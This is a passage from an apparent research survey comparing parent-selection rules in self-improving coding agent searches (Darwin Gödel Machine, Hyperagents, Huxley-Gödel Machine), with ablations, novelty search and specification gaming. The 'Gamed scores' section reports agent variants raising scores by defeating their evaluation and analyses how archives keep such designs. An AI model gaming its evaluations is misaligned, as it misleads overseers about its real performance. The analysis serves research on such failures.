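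Dips like these are common. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalysed the run and found that children scored 1.1 points higher than their parents on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If these differences followed a normal curve, about 44 percent of children would score below their parents. Of the 58 tasks compared, a typical modification repaired about seven and broke about six.

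This supports keeping children that score slightly worse, because many are probably as good as their parents and had an unlucky test. It is weaker evidence for stepping stones. The winner's ancestry includes two dips, but a line without dips might have led to an equally good agent. The only way to find out would be to rerun the search from iteration 4 several times, with and without the weaker child.

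### What the ablations compare

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. One version keeps no archive, and another always builds on the highest-scoring agent. A third keeps the archive and the selection rule but fixes the meta agent, so the starting agent makes every change.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
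| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The largest gap, between the full system and the version with no archive, is the least useful for judging whether keeping weak designs helps. The no-archive version always modifies the newest working agent and discards the previous one, even if the new one scores worse. A search that returned to its best agent after a bad change would avoid this problem without storing any weak designs.

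*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* shows how much selection can do by itself. The paper simulated the runs with random changes that had no effect on average, but kept the measured spread of effects, share of working children and test noise, and the system's rules for choosing parents and admitting children. The simulated full system reached a median best score of 0.51, and the real one reached 0.50. Without the archive, the simulated system reached 0.24 and the real one 0.23.

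On these assumptions, the agents didn't need to be good at choosing what to change. The search could make random changes, keep the lucky ones and build on them, which is impossible if each new agent replaces the last. A search that always built on the best scorer could do this too, so the simulation explains why the version without an archive didn't improve, but it gives no reason to prefer the archive to a search on scores.

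The version that always builds on the best parent is a much fairer comparison. It scored 10.3 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. The SWE-bench gap could be luck, because 90 percent of the simulated runs of the full system ended between 37 and 65 percent, a range that includes this version's 39.7 percent. The Polyglot gap is more convincing, because Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on that benchmark, with an average of 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and this version's 30.0 percent is far below that. But they report only one score for this version on each benchmark, so we don't know how much its results vary.

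If the gap is real, it could arise because the full system spreads its attempts over several good parents or because it occasionally builds on weak ones. The score may also be a poor guide to which agents are worth modifying, as *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues. In the invented archive, most of the benefit would have to come from B, which is not a weak design. Choosing at random among the top three scorers would have separated the two causes. If that rule did as well as the full system, there would be little reason to think the weaker designs contributed anything.

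The comparison also fixes the number of children but not the cost. One SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with a fixed meta agent cost about $10,000. This is probably partly because more of the full system's children worked (51.3 percent, against 32.5 percent in each of the other two versions), so it ran more complete tests. It therefore also had more finished agents to choose its winner from. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more money than one that stalls, but the money saved by using a cheaper search could pay for a second run.

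### Hyperagents: five runs per method

*Hyperagents* repeats its experiment more times, running each method five times for 100 iterations. The task agent and the meta agent are parts of one program, and the meta agent can rewrite both. This matters outside programming, where getting better at a task doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The archive works as before, and in the main experiments the agents can't change the selection rule.

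Each run covered two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted or rejected a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task, and in the final test the agent had to write a reward function that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores with 95 percent confidence intervals.

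| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers weren't in a form the test program could read, so even correct ones counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say part of the early improvement came from learning the interface. An agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5, so roughly 50 of the 71 points between the two medians could come from fixing the format, and about 20 from reviewing better than chance.

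The no-archive version again builds on the newest agent, so it has the same weakness as in the earlier experiment. Its median of 0.0 means at least three of its five runs either never got past the format problem or solved it and then lost the solution. The version with a fixed meta agent had the archive but also had a median of 0.0 on paper review, so storing every agent was not enough when the program that wrote the changes couldn't improve.

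The robot task has a dead end, because a reward that favours a high body can teach the robot to stand tall when jumping is the better solution. The full system almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, and it narrowly beat the default reward, which scored 0.348. But the archive can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which has the same kind of archive, with its instructions adapted by hand to the robot and paper-review tasks. It often remained stuck at standing tall. Its median scores were 0.348 on the robot task and 0.590 on paper review. The full system had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant.

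### Random, self-written and hand-written rules

An appendix to *Hyperagents* compares three versions of the system that keep every working agent and differ only in how they choose parents. One picks at random, another uses the hand-written formula with s and h, and the third starts with random choice and lets the agents rewrite the rule. Each version had five runs, and the scores are averages over the two test tasks. The starting agent scored 0.030.

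| Selection rule | Median score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Written by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The differences between the medians aren't statistically significant, though their order is the one supporters of the formula would expect. The lower end of the hand-written rule's interval is also below that of random choice. Random choice achieved about four fifths of the hand-written rule's gain over the starting agent, so in this experiment having an archive to return to mattered more than how parents were chosen from it.

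That result may make random choice look better than it is. An agent that guesses on paper review (about 0.50) and matches the default robot reward (0.348) would average 0.424, almost exactly the median for random selection. The random version may have learned only the easy part of both tasks. If so, the 0.10 difference between the medians would represent most of the hard progress, but the averages alone can't confirm this. The appendix also didn't include a version that always builds on the best scorer, a competing method that did respectably on SWE-bench.

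The rules written by the agents also favoured little-used parents. In all five runs the agents soon produced variants of a standard formula called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for neglect to the score:

value = rescaled score + *c* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the total number of children, *n* is the number for this design, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. It is tempting to count this as independent support for the hand-written rule, but the formula is a textbook one, and the models behind the agents very likely knew it.

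Adding a bonus to the score has a different effect from multiplying the score by a bonus. In the invented archive, with *N* = 12, *c* = 1 and scores rescaled to run from 0 for D to 1 for A, the values are 2.55 for B, 1.63 for C, 1.60 for D, 1.55 for E and 1.51 for A. B still comes first, but D now ranks above A, because a large enough added bonus can make up for any score. In the hand-written formula, a poor score shrinks the whole weight, so the bonus can't make up for it.

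The agents later added bonuses for diversity and for recent designs, and some of their rules increased exploration when scores stopped varying. Zhang and colleagues think this added complexity explains why the agents' rules didn't beat the simple formula. The experiment also let the newest agent in the archive choose the parents, whatever its score, so a bad rewrite of the rule could take effect immediately.

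## The case for selecting on scores alone, and what the comparisons show

There is a good argument for always building on the best scorer, a rule the *Hyperagents* appendix left out. Child agents are expensive to test, and every child of a weak parent takes the place of a child of a strong one.

The reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run gives an idea of how much choosing a lower-scoring parent reduces the chance of improvement. Children in that run scored 1.1 points above their parents on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the differences were normally distributed and the same spread applied to the invented archive, a child of A (0.50) would have a 56 percent chance of beating A's score. The chance would be 45 percent for a child of B (0.48), 3 percent for a child of E (0.35), less than half a percent for a child of C (0.30), and practically zero for a child of D (0.10).

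Weak designs may have more faults to fix and so improve faster, and a stepping stone may take several generations to lead to better designs. But C's descendants would have to gain 20 points just to match A, and A's descendants would be improving in the meantime.

### A coding agent that follows its score

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built a search of this kind in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. The best agent so far reads the archive of earlier agents and their results, then chooses and makes one improvement to its own code. The search tests the new agent and starts again from whichever agent is now best. It keeps every old agent, but only for the current one to read.

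"Best" here doesn't only mean solving the most tasks. The search calculates

utility = 0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds),

with cost and time capped at those limits, and halves the result if the agent runs out of time. Under this formula, design D's forty calls would count against it, whereas in a grid of niches they earn it a place. The weights need as much care as a behaviour descriptor, though. An agent that gave up on every problem immediately, at no cost, would get 0.50. Going by the published averages, counting the four benchmarks equally and ignoring timeouts, the starting agent got only about 0.59.

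The run took 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. The success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 percent to 53 percent overall. It fell from 44 percent at iteration 12 to 27 percent at iteration 13, then reached 53 percent at iteration 14. After the bad agent at iteration 13, the search could go back to a better one.

Robeyns and colleagues ran the search once, did not compare it with another selection rule, and took the reported scores from the same 50 tasks that guided the search. The starting score was unusually low, partly because the agent had only five minutes per problem. They acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing, which counts for less in ordinary SWE-bench results.

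They also report, as supporters of novelty would expect, that the agent struggled to think of new and workable changes. A poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to a series of variations on it, even though the agent could read the failed attempts in the archive. One remedy is to choose more varied parents, but a search could also keep building on the top scorer and ask it for a different kind of change.

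The search achieved little on mathematics and science questions. The o3-mini model, which the agent used for reasoning, scores 87 and 79 percent on the two benchmarks by itself, but the complete system averaged 76. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted a model already trained to reason. If the code around a model can improve its results only slightly, no rule for choosing parents will produce large gains.

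### Judging a design by its descendants

Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (a different group from the one that wrote *Beneath the Surface*), agree that scores should guide the search. They object to judging a design only by its own score, because a high-scoring design can have disappointing children and a mediocre one can have successful descendants. They use the biological term "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants.

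They define clade-level metaproductivity as the success rate that the best agent in a design's clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[ max U(*a*′) ],

where *a*′ ranges over *a* and all the descendants it will have by then, U is the true success rate, and E averages over everything the search might still do. They prove that a program which knew this number exactly could act as a Gödel machine, accepting or rejecting changes as that ideal program would. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs are free and that every modification costs one unit of budget. It is a result about the exact value, which nobody has, and gives no guarantee for an estimate.

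The estimate is the number of tests passed by a design and its descendants, divided by the number they took. The table shows it for the invented archive, assuming 100 tests per design. A's nine children score 0.46 each, E's two children score 0.35 each, and C's only child scores 0.60.

| Design | Own score | Tests passed by the whole clade | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's child | 0.60 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
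| B | 0.48 | 48 of 100 | 0.48 |
| A | 0.50 | 464 of 1,000 | 0.464 |
| C | 0.30 | 90 of 200 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.35 | 105 of 300 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.10 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |

A drops below B because its children have done worse than it did, and C rises from 0.30 to 0.45 because of one good child.

The search uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each design from a distribution centred near its estimate and modifies the design with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has had few tests, so a little-tested design sometimes beats one with a higher estimate. As the budget runs out, the search narrows all the distributions and concentrates on the designs with the highest estimates. In the example, before any narrowing, C's child would win about 85 percent of the draws, and most of the rest would go to B and A's children. C itself would win less than 1 percent.

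A clade's pass rate is a weighted average of the ancestor's own score and the rates of its children's clades. If the ancestor scored below that average, at least one child's clade must be above it. Such an ancestor can therefore never have the highest estimate, and it gets another child only by a lucky draw. This means the Huxley-Gödel Machine follows the score more closely than the argument for it suggests. In practice, its main change is to lower the estimates of agents that score well but whose children score poorly.

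The method still uses the stepping-stone idea, because it values a modest design for what comes after it. It competes with diversity bonuses because it gives no credit for being unusual. A design gets credit only through its descendants' test results, so it must have descendants first, and D would almost never get any. If a line needed three poor generations before a breakthrough, its estimate would stay low until the breakthrough, and the search would probably have moved to other lines by then. The method can recognise stepping stones that quickly lead to better designs.

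### How well the signals track later success

Wang and colleagues tested whether their estimate predicts success better than the two earlier systems' signals do. After each search finished, they correlated each agent's signals with the score of its best descendant. For their own estimate, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing that descendant, so the estimate came only from the agent's other branches.

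| Signal | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose signal is based on more tests. The clade estimate does best in all four columns, and the scores used by the other two systems are weak but positive predictors.

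The size of the advantage is less certain. Each signal was measured on the tree that its search grew, so the three rows describe different sets of agents. A search gives more descendants to the agents it rates highly, and the best of many descendants tends to score higher than the best of a few through luck alone, so some of the correlation may come from how the search allocates descendants. On SWE-bench the unweighted lead over Robeyns and colleagues' signal is only 0.07, which would be well within the margin of error even with fifty agents per tree.

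### Scores and compute

Wang and colleagues then ran the three searches from the same starting agent, each with up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini did the tasks. On Polyglot, two Qwen models took those roles. The table adds the number of tasks each percentage implies, out of 60 on SWE-bench and, judging by the percentages, 59 on Polyglot.

| Search | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
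|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% (24 tasks) | – | 20.3% (12 tasks) | – |
| Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0% (30) | did not finish | 25.4% (15) | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% (32) | 1,231 | 27.1% (16) | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% (34) | 517 | 30.5% (18) | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine leads by two tasks on each benchmark, which is too little to establish a ranking. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine is more interesting for the score-following rule. On SWE-bench, the score-following search finished only two tasks behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though overlong prompts caused repeated errors after 360 of its 800 tests. On Polyglot, it finished one task behind with a quarter of the CPU-hours.

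CPU-hours measure the machine time set aside for a search, not the price of its model calls. The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves machine time partly by running tests and modifications in parallel. It also allocates tests differently. After each test, it creates a new agent if the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. Otherwise it tests an existing agent again. After 800 tests, that gives about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each. A search that gave every child 60 tests would get through only 13 agents in the same number of tests. The compared systems differ in both the parent rule and the allocation of tests, so the extra two tasks could come from either.

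A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the success rate from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The search had never used 207 of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. On these, the winning agent solved 40.1 percent and the starting agent 34.8 percent. The best human-designed agent on the same model solved 39.6 percent, one task fewer than the winner. The search improved the agent, but these tests didn't include either rival search, so they aren't evidence for any particular rule for choosing parents.

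### Rules that an agent wrote for itself

*Organon* describes a search in which the agent running it can change the search rules partway through. The search covered 21 programming, mathematics and engineering tasks, with up to 100 attempts at each. Every run started by choosing parents by score and keeping only the top scorers. The agent changed how it chose parents in 19 runs and its rule for which candidates to keep in 10.

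Many of the changes made the search follow the score more closely. Scores often differed so little relative to their size that choosing in proportion to them was almost random. In one run, the agent calculated that its rule picked the leader about 27 percent of the time and switched to one that picked it about 58 percent of the time. The new rule then sent six of eight attempts to a leader that no longer improved, and all six did worse. The agent responded by multiplying a candidate's weight by 0.3 for each time it had been chosen in the last four selections.

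The agent also tried several ways of giving weaker candidates a chance.

| Rule | Problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve choices for compact programs | A contest puzzle about stacked boxes | Adopted, with 30 to 55 percent of choices |
| Reserve choices for compact programs | Fast code for one neural network | Dropped after 13 redesigns fell short |
| Keep failed candidates selectable | Fast code for a normalisation step | Adopted, with a small minimum weight |
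| Set aside choices for repairing failures | The stacked-boxes puzzle | Cut from 15 to 8 percent, then removed |
| Credit a parent with its best child's score | Fast code for convolution and division | Cut to 5 percent of the weight |
| Keep the best program for each pattern of results | Reordering database columns | Adopted, then made coarser to merge near-duplicates |

The stacked-boxes run is the best evidence for keeping weaker designs. Large gains from redesign had come only from programs below about 27 kilobytes, presumably because a model can rewrite a short program without breaking it. Keeping only the top scorers had eliminated those programs, so the agent also reserved a place for the best compact one. The final program scored 3,451 on private tests, against 2,083 for the next best method. The agent discovered that program size mattered by measuring which parents had produced gains.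 A person choosing a behaviour descriptor in advance might not have thought of it.

The database run had discarded the only program with the best result on one dataset. That program had been a parent just once, and its child became the ancestor of all the leading programs. The agent then began using earlier programs that had done best on the dataset where the current leader lagged most. This supports keeping specialists, which may score poorly on average.

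In the normalisation run, seven of the first eight candidates scored zero because the test program mishandled one line of their code. These were good designs scored wrongly, so a better test would have helped the search more than tolerance for weak designs. In the stacked-boxes run, repairing failed candidates produced only one program, which scored 1,113, compared with about 9,259 for the starting program.

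The rule that credited a parent with its best child's score resembles clade-level metaproductivity. It ranked a parent with a speedup of 1.13 above a candidate with a speedup of 2.85, and this choice led to the batch's two worst results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a pooled average, which gives a weak parent less credit than its best child's score would and should make this mistake rarer.

*Organon* makes no causal claims about individual rules, because there was only one run per problem and the agent changed many other things at the same time. The agent also acted on very small samples, so a rule that it dropped after 13 attempts might have worked in later ones.

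### Forecasting a change before testing it

A search can also try to improve its children without changing how it chooses their parents. Xie, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecasting program to Hyperagents. One generation works like this:

1. The search picks a parent with the usual Hyperagents formula, and the meta agent drafts a change.
2. A language model reads the draft, the parent's results and the archive, and estimates how likely the child is to solve each task.
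3. If the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's past bias, is below the parent's score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the draft.
4. The search tests the child whatever the forecast was, and stores it in the archive.

Every five generations the meta agent also proposes a new version of the forecaster, which replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five results better. In one case, a prompt change broke the agent's code. The forecaster gave an 88 percent probability that the agent would fail to finish on every task, and the meta agent repaired the code before testing.

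Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 generations. For coding, they averaged the best score so far over the whole run, which rewards finding good agents early. This average was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 for plain Hyperagents, a gain of 46 percent. Forecasting uses many tokens, and the gain fell to 10.9 percent when both methods had the same token budget. On 166 unseen tasks, the gain over the starting agent was 13.25 points with forecasts and 5.42 without.

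It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the forecasts. Xie and colleagues also tested a version that asked the meta agent to reconsider every draft without giving it a forecast. Its children solved 29.25 percent of the ten preliminary tasks on average, compared with 29.50 percent for the forecasting version's children and 17.00 percent for those of plain Hyperagents. On the main measure, the forecasting version had a higher median than the version without forecasts, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Most of the improvement over plain Hyperagents seems to come from asking the meta agent to reconsider its drafts.

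Step 3 triggers a revision when a change looks likely to lower the score, and stepping stones often lower it at first. The search did better with this pressure than without it, so temporary losses can't have been essential to progress on these tasks. However, Xie and colleagues suggest that a later forecaster might look for changes that gain little at first but lead to larger improvements afterwards.

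### Do the comparisons show that weaker designs must stay?

*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) reports that sampling from an archive found better memory designs than greedy selection. A memory design is the code that decides what an agent records from past tasks and what it looks up later. The search samples old designs much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and the final test used separate tasks from the search. But the sampling rule both favours neglected good designs and allows weak ones, so we can't tell from this result which of the two helped.

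Counting the Darwin Gödel Machine's own ablations and the two comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the rule that can reuse weaker designs has beaten the rule that follows the best score in all five comparisons. That is some evidence for reusing weaker designs, but the comparisons are not all independent, because Clune co-wrote both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the paper on memory designs. Wang and colleagues had no stake in either rule, but the gaps in their comparisons were only two tasks and one task.

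Researchers seldom report repeated runs of the score-following rule, although runs with identical settings ended with scores anywhere from 37 to 65 percent in the simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Comparisons are even less reliable when researchers choose agents and report their scores on the same tasks, because a search that finishes testing more agents has more chances to find one that scores well by luck. The full system may have had that advantage in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments.

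The score-following rule has also been a weak baseline, because in its simplest form it takes one noisy score as final. Retesting the leading design on new tasks, or choosing at random among the top three, would fix much of this problem without using any low-scoring designs.

Stronger meta agents could either strengthen or weaken the case for selecting on scores alone. A model that can add a tool and handle its error messages in one rewrite has less need for a poor intermediate version. With GPT-5 as the meta agent, the gap on SWE-bench was 3.3 points, compared with 10.3 in the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, though the budgets and tasks also differed. But once agents are good, most changes make too small a difference for a 60-task test to detect, so the top score becomes a poorer guide to the best parent.

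The evidence supports letting a search return to earlier designs and branch from several good ones. It doesn't show that a search needs designs that score well below its best one. The compact programs in *Organon* are the best sign that it sometimes does, but they come from one run on a problem other than agent design.

An experiment to settle this would compare three rules:

- The search can modify any archived design, with chances based on score and number of children.
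- The same formula applies, but no design more than ten points below the leader can become a parent.
- The search always modifies the top scorer, and retests any new leader on fresh tasks before accepting it.

All three rules would need the same token budget, a final test on tasks not used in the search, and at least two meta agents of different strength. The first two rules differ only in whether weak designs can have children. If the first clearly won, that would support letting weak designs have children. If the first two tied and both beat the third, the benefit would come from spreading attempts among good designs.

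Running enough trials to compare the rules reliably would be expensive. The range in the simulation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between runs. With 80 percent power, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 12 runs per rule, and a 5-point difference about 45. Even the smaller experiment would cost nearly $800,000 for one meta agent at the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 per run. It would cost under $90,000 at $2,400 per run, the cost of the most expensive runs in *Beneath the Surface*.

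Forking the runs would reduce the computation needed for the comparison. Researchers would save an archive halfway through a search and continue from it many times under each of the three rules, so that luck in the first half affected all three equally. They should also retest the winner's ancestors on new tasks. If an ancestor that had scored poorly turned out to be as good as the top-scoring agent at the time, its low score was bad luck, and its success as a parent would not be evidence for stepping stones.

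## Which odd and extreme behaviours these criteria keep

An archive that keeps weak designs may also keep strange ones. Some make hundreds of model calls per task, some behave differently on every run, and some score well without doing the task properly. The rules for storing designs and choosing parents determine how many of these stay and how often the search builds on them.

### The pull towards extremes

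Novelty search ranks candidates by their distance from their nearest neighbours, and the most empty space is often just beyond the most extreme design so far. In the invented archive, designs A to E make 4, 5, 12, 40 and 1 model calls per task. A new design that makes 100 calls would be 60 calls from D and 88 from C, its nearest neighbours, giving it a novelty score of 74. A new design that makes 20 calls would be 8 from C and 15 from B, and would score only 11.5. The search would build on the 100-call design first, even if it solved no tasks and the 20-call design solved half of them.

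The result then depends on how much each change affects the number of calls. If every child makes twice as many calls as its parent, the reward grows along with the cost.

| Calls per task | Novelty score on arrival | Calls needed to test it on 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 6,000 |
| 200 | 130 | 12,000 |
| 400 | 250 | 24,000 |
| 800 | 500 | 48,000 |

If every child makes 20 more calls than its parent, the novelty score of new designs settles at 30, still four times C's 7.5.

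The pull towards extreme behaviour weakens when behaviour has natural limits. Doncieux and colleagues explain that novelty search first explores new areas and, once it has reached them all, returns to those with the fewest candidates. They contrast this with a rule that rewards only distance from the region already explored, which strongly discourages returning to that region. On a descriptor with no upper limit, novelty search can keep pushing into new areas indefinitely. We saw this kind of failure in the maze without outer walls, where robots could earn novelty by wandering off.

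The simplest remedy is a hard limit on calls, like the limit of ten in ShinkaEvolve's search. Measuring calls on a logarithmic scale is a weaker remedy, because every doubling would still earn the same reward. In a grid whose last niche is "30 or more", the 100-call design has to beat D's score of 0.10, and making more calls earns it nothing. The cosine distance between two lists of solved tasks can't exceed 1, so that measure already has a limit.

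*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* adds the score as a second objective alongside novelty. This helps if the search adds the two together and gives the score enough weight. But if the search keeps every candidate that no other beats on both, the most novel design always stays, even with a score of zero.

Optimising for score can also produce extremes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes early experiments in which evolved programs grew until testing them severely slowed the search. The experiments didn't reward size, but random changes were less likely to break a program made mostly of code that did nothing. Agent designs may not grow for this reason, because a language model doesn't edit code at random. Still, an archive of bloated designs doesn't prove that a novelty reward caused the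 bloat.

### How noise passes for novelty

A search can also mistake erratic behaviour for new behaviour. The best-known example comes from research on curiosity, in which a program learns by trial and error and earns a reward for reaching situations it can't predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained such programs in 54 simulated environments. At each step, the program predicted a summary of what it would see next, and its reward was the squared error of that prediction.

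The better of the two main versions beat random play in 75 percent of the Atari games without seeing the score. In Breakout, for instance, breaking bricks creates patterns the program hasn't seen before, so curiosity leads it to collect points. When both players in a game of Pong were curious, their rallies became so long that they broke the game emulator.

To show how curiosity can go wrong, Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. A program that learned only from that reward never found it, while a curious program usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious programs learned far more slowly, although some learned to reach the reward reliably after much longer training.

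The television attracts the program because its random channels keep producing prediction errors, even if the program has a perfect model of the maze. In an ordinary room, the error falls as the program learns what to expect. Burda and colleagues point out that a program can have the same problem in an environment that isn't truly random if it learns badly or sees only part of its surroundings.

They hadn't noticed this effect in their games, so they built a special maze. The danger therefore depends on whether the program can trigger a source of randomness in its environment. Agent designs have one built in, because a language model usually samples its answers, so the same design can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

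How much this matters for an archive depends on the descriptor. Suppose that a design has the same chance *p* of solving every task, independently each time, and that the search tests an exact copy of it. The number of tasks on which the two disagree will average

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × number of tasks.

If a design solves each of 60 tasks with probability *p* = 0.5, it and an identical copy will disagree on an average of 30 tasks. A design that always solves the same 30 tasks would be at distance zero from its copy. Under cosine distance, which Group-Evolving Agents uses, a design is roughly 1 − *p* from its copy, so one that solves each task one time in ten would be at a distance of about 0.9, close to the maximum.

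Real agents solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, so the actual distances would be smaller. The curiosity experiments also didn't search over agent designs, and an archive that compares candidates with their neighbours works differently from a reward for prediction errors. But the arithmetic suggests that an unreliable family of designs could keep looking new without changing.

Running every task several times reduces the problem but requires more testing. With five runs per task, comparing pass rates instead of single results lowers the distance between a design with *p* = 0.5 and its copy from about 0.5 to 0.17. For *p* = 0.1, the distance falls only from 0.9 to about 0.64.

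Curiosity researchers have looked for solutions that need less computation. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Schmidhuber in 1991, which proposed rewarding only prediction errors that shrink over time. OMNI's learning-progress measure uses a similar idea. Another method ignores everything the program can't influence, but it fails when the program controls the source of the noise. An agent design in effect has this control, because its code can set how randomly the model samples its answers.

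*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues more generally that a program that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime learning irrelevant facts. Even learning a simplified model of the world can be wasteful. If a region nearly always leads to large losses, the program should avoid it instead of studying it in detail. The same objection applies to an archive that collects many different ways to fail at coding tasks.

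### Rules satisfied in unintended ways

Programs often satisfy the literal wording of a rule instead of what its author meant. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 surprising results from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Some are examples of this. In others, the search exploited a bug, found a valid solution that nobody expected, or produced something that resembles a living organism.

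In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, expecting limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which turned somersaults to keep going. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

In a second example, Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have a stock of different gaits, so that it could find one that still worked after an injury. They used MAP-Elites, with the share of time that each foot touched the ground as the features. They assumed that nothing could fill the niche in which all six feet stayed off the ground, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

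MAP-Elites also surprised Ecarlat and colleagues, who were using a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box clumsily. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside, which let the arm carry it to many more positions.

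The falling creatures came from a search that selected on scores alone, and the two robot results came from a quality-diversity method. The elbow walker isn't really a failure, since a robot with damaged feet might need that gait. It is odd because the grid included an odd niche. Any niche people wouldn't normally think to use may produce a solution they wouldn't expect.

The same literal reading can also make an archive look more varied than it is. Suppose the meta agent adds six model calls to design A and ignores their output. The new design makes ten calls, still scores 0.50, and replaces C in the niche for 10 to 29 calls. A second copy of A, with 26 such calls added, replaces D. All four niches are still full, and total quality rises from 1.25 to 1.85, but the archive now holds only two ideas, A and E. This example is invented, but the grid's rules allow it.

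Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their candidates do and to search for loopholes in advance. For agents, this means reading the logs of the designs that occupy niches, especially niches that seemed hard to fill.

### Gamed scores

Sakana AI reports that some variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised a score by defeating the way it was measured. The fault is in the measurement, and a search on scores alone could have the same problem. The selection rules differ in what happens to such a design afterwards.

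Suppose the invented archive gains a design F that makes six calls per task. F solves 20 percent of the tasks but scores 0.90 by gaming the evaluation. Researchers later correct the score to 0.20. The table gives F's chance of becoming the next parent before it has any children.

| Selection rule | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top scorer | 100% | 0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine formula | 61% | 7% |
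| Grid with four niches | 25% | 25% |

The score-following rule is the most exposed to the scoring error at first, but it recovers best. In the grid, the search deletes A when F replaces it. Correcting the score doesn't bring A back, so F keeps the niche until another design scores above 0.20. An archive that never deletes designs still has A and can return to it once someone finds the error.

Keeping everything also has a drawback, because the system that Zhang and colleagues built can still pick F and its descendants as parents. If F had nine working children that all copied its trick, and the archive also held A's nine children with scores of 0.46, F's family would receive about 68 percent of the choices. Correcting only F's score would hardly help, because nearly all of the family's weight comes from the children. Correcting all ten scores to 0.20 would reduce the family's share to about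 9 percent, which is still too much for designs that nobody wants.

The researchers could delete the whole family, but they might lose useful changes made by F's descendants. Retesting the family with a repaired measurement would be better if they have the resources.

### The case that open-ended search is hard to control

These mechanisms are part of a wider dispute about open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without aiming at one fixed result. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that such a search raises its own safety problems. Their concern carries some weight because Lehman and Clune helped develop the methods in question.

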